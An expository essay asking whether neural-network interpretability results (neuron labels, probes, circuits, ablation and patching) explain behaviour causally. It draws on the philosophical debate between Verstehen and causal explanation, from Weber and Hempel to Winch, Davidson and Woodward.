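# Do interpretability results explain neural network behaviour, or only make it intelligible?

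## Neural networks, interpretability results, and the difference between a label and a cause

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Researchers look at the numbers a network computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers stand for and what they do. They have labelled single neurons, drawn diagrams of small sub-networks, found directions that seem to stand for concepts, and written plain-English accounts of how a network reaches an answer.

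People disagree about what interpretability results achieve. A result might identify what a network's behaviour depends on, so that someone who knew it could predict what would happen if those things changed. Or it might only describe the behaviour in familiar terms.

Here, an *explanation* is an account of what a behaviour depends on. An account is *intelligible* to a person if they can grasp it and reason with it, whether or not it is true.

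### What a network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step is a *neuron*, or *unit*. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 1 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5. The function's output is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, each of which works on the output of earlier ones, and the units between the network's input and output are called *hidden* units.

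A *language model* is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most current ones are transformers, a design in which layers of ordinary neurons alternate with *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head gives high scores to some of the earlier words and brings over information from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes all these components as reading from and writing to a *residual stream*, a list of numbers, kept for each position, to which every component adds its output.

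A training program, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Barez and colleagues observe that engineers specify how the model learns, but not what it learns. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes such models as "grown, not built".

A neural network can be poorly understood even though anyone with its weights can inspect each one and compute the output for any input. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still have no explanation of what it does in a specific context. The weights are the same when a model answers "Paris" as when it answers "Rome". Each answer results from a vast number of multiplications, and a full list of them would not show which ones made the model give that answer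 rather than the other.

The weights are still informative, because a researcher with a copy of the network can change anything in it, rerun it and get an exact result. But each rerun answers only one question, and the researcher gets no guidance on which changes are worth trying. The weights describe the network completely, but they are not intelligible, because no person can hold billions of them in mind and reason with them.

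### The kinds of result

The simplest result is a label on a neuron. A researcher collects the inputs that produce the neuron's highest activations, looks for what they share, and writes a label such as "days of the week". A language model can write the label instead. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

This works poorly for *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason for them is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the network's processing, that researchers take a neuron or a direction to represent. Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 active together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean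 bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so the scheme adds no capacity, but 100 neurons make 4,950 pairs. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If concepts sit in combinations of neurons, then we should label *directions*. We can treat the activations of a layer of three neurons as the coordinates of a point in space. If text about cats gives, on average, activations of 0.8, 0 and 0.35, the arrow from zero to that point is a candidate cat direction. To score a new input, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number and add the results. Activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.665, while 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.035. A *probe* is a small classifier that scores inputs in a similar way, usually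 with numbers fitted to labelled examples.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out one task. The standard example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. According to Millière and Buckner, when such a head processes the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word after the first, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

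Text accounts range from a sentence about one component to a description of a whole procedure. A person, another model, or the model under study may write them.

### Ablation, patching and steering

All of these results can come from observation alone. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations and looks for patterns. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run, lets the calculation continue from the changed value, and compares the output with the normal one.

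*Ablation* removes an activation, typically by setting it to zero. *Patching* replaces it with the activation from a run on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the method with an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store a component's activation. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. *Steering* adds a vector to an activation. For example, a researcher might add a multiple of the cat direction and see whether the model starts writing about cats.

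### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows why anyone would go to this trouble. It takes three digits and outputs their sum. It has two hidden units: A adds the first two digits, and B adds all three. The output is

$$\text{output} = 0 \times A + 1 \times B.$$

For the digits 1, 2, 3, unit A's activation is 3, unit B's is 6, and the output is 6. The network is a simplified version of one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which had an additional idle unit.

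Now suppose a researcher can see the activations but not the weights. She finds that A equals the sum of the first two digits on every input, and labels it that way. The label is true and easy to understand, and it suggests that the network adds the first two digits and then the third, much as a person would. The correlation between A and the output, about 0.82 for random digits, also seems to support this account.

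The story is false, because nothing flows from A to the output. Interventions on A bring this out. For the input 1, 2, 3:

| Intervention on A | Output if the story were true | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Ablate (set A to 0) | 3 | 6 |
| Patch from a run on 4, 5, 6 (set A to 9) | 12 | 6 |
| Steer (add 1 to A) | 7 | 6 |

The same operations on B give outputs of 0, 15 and 7. B's label, "the sum of all three digits", is therefore a modest explanation of the output, because it describes something the output depends on, and anyone who knows it can predict what a change to B will do. A's label is true of A but explains nothing about the output.

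In a network this small, one could read the zero off the weights without an experiment. In a large model, there is usually no single weight to check, because a unit feeds many others across many layers and its effects may cancel or die out on the way. Records of activations can't distinguish an A from a B either, so someone has to change the unit and see what happens.

Probes have this weakness, since a probe on unit A would recover the sum of the first two digits perfectly. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't be evidence that the pond represents the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those with causal tests.

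### Idle units in real models

Trained models carry a lot of information that happens to correlate with other information, and researchers keep finding cases in them that look like unit A. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from Konrad and colleagues, in which a probe can read the moral framing of a case from a model's activations, yet that information has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Such findings weigh against the objection that the toy network is rigged and that training would be unlikely to produce a unit with no use.

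The GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL were less accurate than A's label, which was true. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 neurons from those with the highest-scoring labels. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted its label, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the label. One "days of the week" neuron activated on a mention of Wednesday but not of Thursday, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The team then used patching to test for causal effects. For a neuron with a label about years, they could use prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is" and check whether a swapped activation changed the answer to match the prompt it came from. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

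Part of the problem is how people label features. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) points out that labels are usually based only on the inputs that activate a feature, although the feature's role in the model depends just as much on how it affects the output. Descriptions based on which words a feature makes more likely captured its effects better than input-based ones, and combining the two worked best overall.

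*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct analogue of the toy. It examines a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and uses a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into many candidate features) to break the probe's direction into parts. Some of those parts also ranked high for influence on the model's answer, and removing them flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, against 1% for random features, though it shifted the probe's own reading far more. The split is less clean than in the toy because the parts only the probe relied on still had some effect on answers, and this is a small preprint with one model and one main task. Still, the results are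 hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses whatever a probe reads.

The same gap appears when researchers try to use a readable direction to change a model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour, for truthfulness and sentiment, and finds that they differ in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes identified clinical hazards from the models' activations almost perfectly, but the models' answers lagged by more than 50 percentage points. Of four intervention methods, only one corrected more errors than it introduced, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards. This second result is harder to interpret, because the models may not use what the probes found, or they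 may use it and the interventions were too crude to exploit it.

### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can miss a part that matters or implicate one that doesn't. Ablation may miss a part because some models contain backup components that are normally inactive and take over when the usual one is removed. If the toy network had contained a spare copy of B that switched on whenever B went to zero, ablating B would not have changed the output.

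Makelov and colleagues built a second toy network to show the opposite error. It has three hidden units and outputs the number it is given. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 connects to the output with a weight of 2, but its activation is zero on every ordinary input. Unit 3 copies the input and connects to the output with a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output on ordinary inputs. On an input of 1, the activations are 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1.

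Patching unit 1 from a run on the input 5 leaves the output at 1. Patching unit 2 does too, since that unit is zero in both runs. But suppose a researcher suspects that the feature is spread over the two units and patches along the direction halfway between them. This raises both activations by 2, so the three units' activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the number she hoped to see. Her patch has copied information from unit 1, where it had no effect on the output, into unit 2, whose connection to the output the network never uses on its own.

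Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in language models, including on factual recall. The risk is greatest when a search procedure looks for the direction that changes the output most, because it may select a mixture of this sort. *Faithfulness* is how closely an account matches what the network computes, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. To establish it, researchers therefore need to show both that patching changes the output as expected and that the patched direction is part of the computation the model ordinarily uses.

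## The dispute over understanding people: Verstehen against causal explanation

People usually account for what someone did by giving her reasons. For example, she left the party early because she wanted to catch the last train. This reason makes her leaving intelligible, but historians, sociologists and philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether it also explains her leaving the way a hard frost explains a burst pipe. The German word *Verstehen* refers to understanding an action by grasping the meaning or reasons it had for the person who did it. Its defenders hold that studying people requires this kind of understanding, though studying frost does not. Their opponents reply that grasping reasons is at most a way of guessing at causes.

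### Explaining nature and understanding minds

The historian Johann Gustav Droysen framed the dispute in his *Outline of the Principles of History* (1868), which assigned explanation to physical science and understanding to history. Historians work from remains such as letters, laws and buildings. Droysen thought that these remains express people's inner lives, and that historians can make sense of them because historians have inner lives of the same general kind. We cannot understand a falling stone in this way, because it has no inner life.

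The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey argued for the distinction in an 1894 essay on psychology, which contains its best-known formula: we explain nature, but we understand mental life. In physics, he argued, we perceive separate events and have to connect them by hypothesis, whereas we experience our own mental life as already connected. When a man reads a bad letter, feels disappointed and decides to stay at home, he experiences the disappointment as being about the letter, rather than inferring from repeated trials that the letter disappointed him.

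At best this covers a person's knowledge of himself. To understand anyone else, Dilthey thought, we start from outward expressions, such as words, gestures and works of art, and "re-experience" the thoughts and feelings behind them. Critics have called this naive for assuming that scholars can transport themselves into another culture at will. Harrington (2013), in *Dilthey, Empathy and Verstehen*, rejects the complaint and reads Dilthey's work on hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) as a sophisticated defence of the role of feeling in understanding. Even on that reading, a historian might vividly re-experience Caesar's ambition when Caesar had in fact crossed the Rubicon because he feared prosecution, and the vividness of the experience would not reveal the mistake.

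### Weber's two demands

According to Ringer's *Max Weber's Methodology*, the dominant view in German universities in the time of the sociologist Max Weber was that scholars should understand historical actions and not explain them causally. Weber combined the two in *Definition of Sociology*, a translated extract from the opening chapter of *Economy and Society* (1921), which describes sociology as a science that interprets social action in order to explain it causally. He also dropped the requirement that scholars re-experience what the people they study went through, since imagining oneself in Caesar's place helps but is not necessary for understanding him.

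Weber separates two kinds of understanding. We have direct observational understanding when we see a man swinging an axe and recognise that he is chopping wood. We have explanatory understanding when we know his motive, which may be to earn a wage, supply himself with firewood, get some recreation or work off a fit of rage. Each motive places the chopping in a wider context in which it makes sense.

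The trouble is that all of them make sense. Weber says that even a clear interpretation remains "only a peculiarly plausible hypothesis" about causes until someone checks it against events. People's conscious motives may hide from them the motives that drive their actions. Actions that look alike to an observer may come from very different or even opposite motives. A person may also have conflicting impulses, all of which we can understand, and often we can estimate their relative strength only by seeing what the person does.

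So Weber asks that an interpretation be adequate in two ways. It has *adequacy on the level of meaning* when its parts form a typical and sensible whole by our habits of thought and feeling. It has *causal adequacy* when experience gives us grounds to think that events will probably go that way. In his example, the solution to a sum that is correct by our norms of calculation is adequate in meaning. A causally adequate account of someone doing the sum would concern how likely people are to get it right or to make a typical mistake. Without an interpretation that makes sense of them, even exact frequencies are an incomprehensible statistic, but we have no reason to think that a sensible interpretation describes what people do unless we also have evidence of how they are likely to act.

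Gresham's law passes both tests. We can easily see why a rational person with two coins of the same face value would spend the one with less silver and keep the other, and records show that the undervalued coins did disappear from circulation. The historian Eduard Meyer's thesis about the Persian Wars does less well. Meyer held that the battles of Marathon, Salamis and Plataea did much to shape Western civilisation, and he drew on the attitudes of Greek oracles and prophets towards the Persians. The only direct check is how the Persians behaved where they won, as in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor, and Weber thinks this check must remain unsatisfactory in some respects.

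Historians often have only an "imaginary experiment", in which they imagine one motive absent and work out what would probably have followed. Weber calls this dangerous and uncertain, but it is closer to the question at issue than his frequencies are. A survey showing that most woodcutters work for wages does not settle whether a particular woodcutter, who is both paid and furious, would have stopped chopping if his employer had stopped paying him.

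Weber thought interpretation gave sociology something the natural sciences can't have. Biologists can observe cells and generalise about them, but they can't understand a cell's conduct from within. He added that interpretation also makes sociology's results more hypothetical and fragmentary.

### Abel's neighbour and Hempel's laws

The sociologist Theodore Abel asked in "The Operation Called Verstehen" (1948) what people do when they claim to understand. In one of his examples, a cold spell sets in one April, and his neighbour gets up from his desk, chops some wood, carries it indoors, lights a fire and goes back to work. Abel concludes that the neighbour felt chilly and wanted to get warm. He reaches this conclusion by translating the drop in temperature into a feeling (being cold) and the fire into a purpose (getting warm), then connecting the two with a rule of thumb from his own experience,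 that people who feel cold look for warmth.

In another example, fewer people in a farming area marry in years when the crops fail. A crop failure lowers incomes, and we imagine that this makes farmers anxious. We know from our own experience that worried people are reluctant to take on new commitments such as marriage, so the correlation seems to make sense. But nobody has observed the anxiety. Abel concludes that Verstehen relieves our unease about unfamiliar behaviour and gives us hunches from which we can form hypotheses. It can't verify them, because the interpreter is only applying what he already believes from personal experience. Experiments, statistics or other objective tests are needed to find out how probable a connection is.

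We can strengthen his case. If marriages had gone up after bad harvests, we would have understood that too, because two poor households save money by becoming one. Since we would have found either result intelligible, intelligibility is no evidence about which one occurred.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had come to a similar view from a general theory of explanation. On his *covering-law model*, which he applied to history in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942), we explain an event by showing that it follows from general laws together with the conditions beforehand:

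$$\underbrace{L_1,\dots,L_m}_{\text{general laws}},\ \underbrace{C_1,\dots,C_n}_{\text{prior conditions}}\ \Rightarrow\ \underbrace{E}_{\text{event}}$$

Hempel's example is a car radiator that cracks overnight. The conditions include the car standing in the street, the radiator being full of water and tightly closed, and the temperature falling below freezing. The laws specify when water freezes and how its pressure rises if it has no room to expand. Together, the conditions and laws entail that the radiator cracks. Hempel also allowed for statistical laws, which make the event probable rather than certain.

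Historians hardly ever state laws, and Hempel thought that most of their accounts were sketches that further research would have to fill in. He regarded empathy as a heuristic device for coming up with hypotheses. It isn't enough for an explanation, because a historian can empathise with someone and still give a false account. Nor is it necessary, because a historian who can't empathise with a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain the ruler's acts from the principles of abnormal psychology.

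William Dray objected, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), that this misdescribes what historians are after. His example was the historian G. M. Trevelyan's question of why Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland in 1688, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis calculated that a landing would bring civil war and long troubles in England, and that he could meanwhile conquer Europe at his leisure. We can understand his decision from this reasoning without a law about how kings behave. In what Dray called *rational explanation*, the historian reconstructs the agent's calculation until she can see that his action was appropriate, given his beliefs and aims.

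Hempel replied that an act may have been the thing to do and still not have happened, since people often fail to do the sensible thing. Dray's account shows that Louis had good grounds for withdrawing, but not why he withdrew. To get that far, Hempel argued, the historian has to reason like this:

1. Louis was in a situation of kind C.
2. Louis was a rational agent at the time.
3. In a situation of kind C, any rational agent will (or very probably will) do x.
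4. Therefore Louis did x.

Premise 3 is about what rational agents do, whereas Dray's principle was about what is appropriate, and this change turns the rational explanation into a covering-law explanation. As a criticism of Dray this seems right, because appraising an act does not explain why it occurred. But Davidson, who shared Hempel's view that reasons are causes, came to doubt that anyone could test premise 3.

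### Identifying what there is to explain

Abel treated the marriage rate as plain data and Verstehen as a story added to it afterwards. But compiling the rate already requires understanding what people are doing. Two people who stand in a building, say some words and sign a paper are getting married, rather than rehearsing or acting in a play, because of what they and their community take them to be doing. An observer without the concept of marriage could film every movement in the district and still not know which events to count.

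This idea is central to the British philosopher Peter Winch's *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). Winch argued that people's concepts partly define their actions, so an investigator needs to understand those concepts before she can form any hypothesis about causes. She may use technical terms of her own, but only if they connect with the concepts people already use. For example, few business people speak of liquidity preference, but an economist can because the term connects with ideas they do use, such as money and risk.

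Winch also thought that Weber had misunderstood the role of statistics. Someone could know how likely each Chinese word is to occur in any given context and still not understand Chinese. Likewise, an observer who mistakes a tribe's rites for bad science needs a better interpretation, which he cannot get from figures on how often the tribe performs them.

Winch's test case was the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had described in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande consult an oracle by poisoning a fowl and asking a question, and the answer depends on whether the bird dies. Sometimes the oracle is wrong. According to passages from Evans-Pritchard in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970), the Azande see as clearly as anyone that these errors need explaining, but they explain them by another mystical notion,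 such as witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo. Each failure therefore confirms another part of their system of beliefs.

The Azande also believe that witchcraft is inherited. A European would probably infer that if one man is proven to be a witch, his whole clan must be witches. The Azande understand this reasoning but do not accept its conclusion, and they leave the apparent contradiction unresolved. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Europeans were right about witchcraft and the Azande were wrong.

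In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch disputed this. As quoted in *Synopsis of Winch*, he denied that Zande notions of witchcraft are a theoretical system for gaining "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world". If so, the European who presses for a contradiction misunderstands the Azande, because he is refuting a theory they don't hold. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) warns against reading this as a complaint that Evans-Pritchard disagreed with the Azande. According to *The Debate Over the Rationality of Magic*, Winch wanted to know within which framework one judges that there are no witches.

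Winch is persuasive about the risk of misidentifying a practice, but less so when he argues that the practice is beyond outside criticism. The Azande consult the oracle because they want answers, and according to Evans-Pritchard they think a false answer needs explaining. They therefore have some common ground with a European who cares whether predictions come true.

Charles Taylor extended the point from beliefs to institutions in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971). He argued, for example, that people can negotiate only if they see themselves as separate parties with their own interests, who may reach an agreement or walk away. In a village that settles everything by consensus, people may talk until they agree, but they aren't negotiating. A survey of each villager's attitudes would miss this, because the difference lies in their shared practices, not in anyone's private opinions.

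Taylor accepted the drawback of this. An interpreter can defend a reading only by appeal to other readings, because no data are free of interpretation. If someone doesn't see why a reading is convincing, the interpreter may eventually have nothing left to tell him except to improve his own insight. Abel could have cited this admission as evidence for his side.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the anti-causal position its most exact form. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he set a *practical inference* against Hempel's laws:

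1. A intends to bring about p.
2. A believes that he cannot bring about p unless he does a.
3. Therefore A sets himself to do a.

Suppose a woman wants to be let into a house, believes that she must ring the bell, and presses the button. Von Wright argued that her intention doesn't cause her action in the ordinary sense, because we can't establish either one independently of the other. We have to credit her with an intention to establish that she was ringing the bell and not just leaning on the wall, but we have to look at what she does, and interpret that as intentional too, to find out what she intended.

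He also saw that the premises do not guarantee the action in advance. He imagined a man who has resolved to kill a tyrant, stands in front of him with a loaded revolver, and does nothing, although nothing prevents him. We need not say that he changed his mind. The inference is therefore binding only in retrospect, once there is an action to explain. This is a serious limitation, because we can't use the schema to explain why one man with the intention fired and another did not.

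### Having a reason and acting on it

When the American philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963 (now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*. Davidson agreed with Winch's side that when we learn someone's reason, we redescribe the action and fit it into a familiar pattern. He denied only that this rules out a causal explanation.

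He starts by defining a *primary reason* as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a value, a sense of duty), together with a belief that this action is of that kind. A primary reason applies to an action under a particular description. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish for light is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler.

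A primary reason always justifies an action in a thin sense, since it shows that the action had something in its favour from the agent's point of view. But a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. A man who exercises, wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help might still go to the gym only for the company. The thin justification is the same whether or not he exercises because he wants to lose weight, so the word "because" adds something beyond that justification.

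Davidson argues that a wider context cannot supply the missing part. He takes an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, in which a driver raises his arm to signal. The driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and knows how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he raised it to wave to a friend. If we reply that in this context he raised it *in order to* signal, we have assumed the connection we were trying to account for.

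Two men may both want to lose weight and both exercise, though only one exercises because of that wish. Causation would explain the difference, since the wish would have caused only one man's exercise, and we already understand what it means to explain an event by its cause. Davidson concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause, because nobody had offered another workable account of the "because".

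This last step depends on there being no rival account, and later critics have challenged it. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, agrees that reasons are causes but thinks that several non-causal theories have since met Davidson's challenge. He argues instead that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence unless reasons caused actions. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that causal theorists must appeal to the strength of motives to explain why one reason won out over another, and that their opponents can make the same appeal. These objections weaken the claim that only causation can distinguish the reason someone had from the reason on which he acted, but any theory of action still has to draw that distinction.

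Davidson also answered the argument, common at the time, that reasons cannot cause actions because causes must be logically distinct from their effects and reasons are not logically distinct from actions. He replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. If a fire caused a burn, we can describe the fire as "the cause of the burn". The sentence "the cause of the burn caused the burn" is then true by logic alone, but the fire still caused the burn. Von Wright's later version of the argument is harder to answer in this way, but it concerns how we establish what someone's intentions are and does not show that intentions have no effects.

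Davidson argued that we can know what caused an event without knowing a law that predicts it. He was sure that a rock had broken a window because he saw it happen, though he knew no law that predicts which blows break which windows. He held that a causal claim implies that some law covers the case, but perhaps in quite different terms. If page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the catastrophe it caused, no one would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. The laws behind human action may likewise be stated in neurological or chemical terms, without reference to reasons.

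Hempel wanted a law linking reasons to actions, but Davidson argues in a later essay in the same collection that there isn't a useful one. Suppose Ada presses seven, two, nine and the cube root key because she wants the cube root of 729. A law that people do whatever they believe will get them what they want would cover this case, but it would be false, and not even a good approximation. Davidson suggests comparing how many adulteries people commit with how many they contemplate. Adding "if they are rational" doesn't help, because people also act on bad reasons. And if "rational" just means that a person's reasons will lead them to act on this occasion, the law can't be tested.

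He had spent about three years on experiments in decision theory, which treats choices as the product of measurable preferences and degrees of belief. He writes that once the experimenters gave "prefers" a clear behavioural meaning, the theory was easy to test and obviously false. When a subject's choices didn't fit the theory, the experimenters could also say that the subject no longer saw an option as the same one.

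A matching desire and belief can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses a case from Davidson's later work. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. The requirement does leave Davidson's "because" partly unexplained, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as still the dominant position.

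We also cannot simply ask the agent. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles and sincerely says he did it to spare Charles pain. He did want that, but he also wanted Charles out of the way, and he may be wrong about which of the two motives led him to act.

### Charity and alien concepts

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that it makes no sense to suppose that some people's concepts could be so foreign that we could never understand what they do. Winch's view might lead us to expect such people, because he held that we can identify an action only through the agent's concepts.

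He begins with how we interpret speech. A ketch sails by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the second mast is in a different place on each. Your companion may have misjudged where the second mast is. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't settle either what he believes or what he means without knowing the other.

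With a wholly unknown language, we would have to do this for every sentence at once. Davidson argues that we could start only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, and matching the sentences they hold true with conditions that, as far as we can tell, hold. This is the *principle of charity*. An interpreter can't do without it, because she can't find fault with the speakers' beliefs until she has attributed some to them. Once she has a large base of agreement, she can find particular errors.

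Could there be a language that no one could translate into ours at all? We would need some reason to think that it was a language. If a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, told us that he was translating from Plutonian, which we can't, we should wonder whether we had understood his word for "translating".

Philosophers have also proposed that something is a conceptual scheme if it organises the world or fits experience. Davidson replies that organising the world, like organising a closet, requires separate things to arrange, and that if we can pick out the same things as the speakers of another language, we have already begun to translate it. He adds that fitting all possible experience is the same as being true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable, and he argues that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation into one we know.

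If translation fails only in places, we can describe the failure against the background of what we share. But then we don't have to say that the speakers have different concepts, because we could say instead that they have different beliefs. Davidson concludes that we can't intelligibly say that people's conceptual schemes differ, and so can't say that everyone shares one either.

Evans-Pritchard could report what the Azande thought about witches only because he agreed with them about many ordinary things, such as chickens, illness and who was related to whom. Given that agreement, he could say that they held false beliefs about witches, and Winch could say that "witch" is a poor translation of their word. On Davidson's view, no evidence compels us to prefer one description to the other.

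*Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) objects that Davidson's argument reduces every contrast between scheme and content to a single Kantian version. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, thinks that Davidson illustrates what he set out to refute, because he in effect treats charity as part of what makes something a conceptual scheme. A simpler worry is that our inability to recognise a language doesn't show that nobody speaks it.

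Charity is also awkward for Capraru's argument. If interpreters must assign beliefs and desires that make people look mostly reasonable, then some of the match between reasons and actions results from the method of interpretation, and not all of it can be evidence that reasons cause actions. For the same reason, making someone's conduct look sensible doesn't show that an interpretation is better than another that also does so, since this is a condition of interpreting the conduct at all.

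### What each side established

Sociologists still divide their work this way. In their reply to a 2014 article by Duncan Watts, Turco and Zuckerman take up his distinction between a Verstehen mode, which aims to help readers empathise with the people described, and a causal mode, which looks for mechanisms that generalise.

The defenders of Verstehen established that we must interpret what people do before we can explain it. No one can ask why the number of marriages fell without being able to recognise a marriage, and better statistics do not remove that need. Davidson accepted this, although he defended causal explanation. He held that a reason explains an action only when the action is described in a way that shows what the agent saw in it. Abel's claim that Verstehen only supplies hunches is therefore too strong, because researchers also need Verstehen to identify what the hunches are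 about.

The causal side showed that an interpreter can get all of this right and still not know why the person acted. Weber's woodcutter may be both paid and furious. "He is earning his wage" and "he is working off his anger" are then both intelligible, and both name motives he really has. But they have different implications for what he would have done if the pay had stopped, or if no one had made him angry, and making either explanation clearer or more sympathetic will not settle that.

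Neither side gave a satisfactory account of this dependence. Human action follows few laws of the kind Hempel wanted, and Weber's frequencies describe groups, but the question is often about one person. Davidson relied on an ordinary notion of cause that he could not fully explain. Later philosophers have tried to do better by appealing to interventions and mechanisms.

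## What would count as explaining a network: the main positions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives one of the best-known accounts of what it means for one thing to depend on another. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. An explanation of Y describes what Y depends on in this sense, so it lets us work out what would have happened to Y if those things had been different.

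This deals with cases that caused problems for Hempel's covering-law model. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, discuss one about salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, a wizard has hexed this salt, and so it dissolves. The premises are true, one of them is general, and the conclusion follows. But the salt would have dissolved without the hex. In the toy network that adds three digits, unit A is like the hex. Its activation appears in the full calculation of the output, but changing it does not change the output.

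### Parts and what they do

Someone can know that turning the key starts the car without knowing how it does so. Philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel hold that a good explanation often has to show how a phenomenon is produced by describing its mechanism: the parts, what each does, and how they work together. For example, an explanation of how cells make proteins names parts such as ribosomes and messenger RNA, describes what they do (the RNA binds to the ribosome and moves through it), and gives the order of events up to the release of the finished protein.

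Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree with the philosophers Kästner and Crook that interpretability researchers are ultimately looking for explanations of this kind. Such an explanation requires more than finding a component that matters. Ablating unit B in the toy network shows that the output depends on B. A mechanistic explanation would add that B sums the three digits and that the output copies B. In a real network, researchers also have to find out what the parts are, because neurons and attention heads often have no single job. Williams and colleagues cite Kästner and Crook for the view that this takes something like the ordinary scientific method, combining several kinds of experiment and repeatedly revising hypotheses.

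Williams and colleagues add that researchers who want to understand a network's internals should still study its behaviour closely. Different procedures tend to produce different errors. If a child says that 27 + 35 is 52, we can guess without looking inside her head that she is probably adding column by column and forgetting to carry. A network's errors and its responses to unusual inputs can similarly suggest which mechanism to look for, or count against a proposed one.

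### Understanding, and whether it needs the truth

A correct explanation may be of no use to someone who can't follow it, so philosophers have also tried to say what understanding requires. Henk de Regt holds that we understand a phenomenon scientifically if we have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. Whether they can depends on their training and period. Seventeenth-century physicists generally found only pushes and collisions intelligible, but after Newton's success, later physicists came to regard attraction at a distance as a model of intelligibility.

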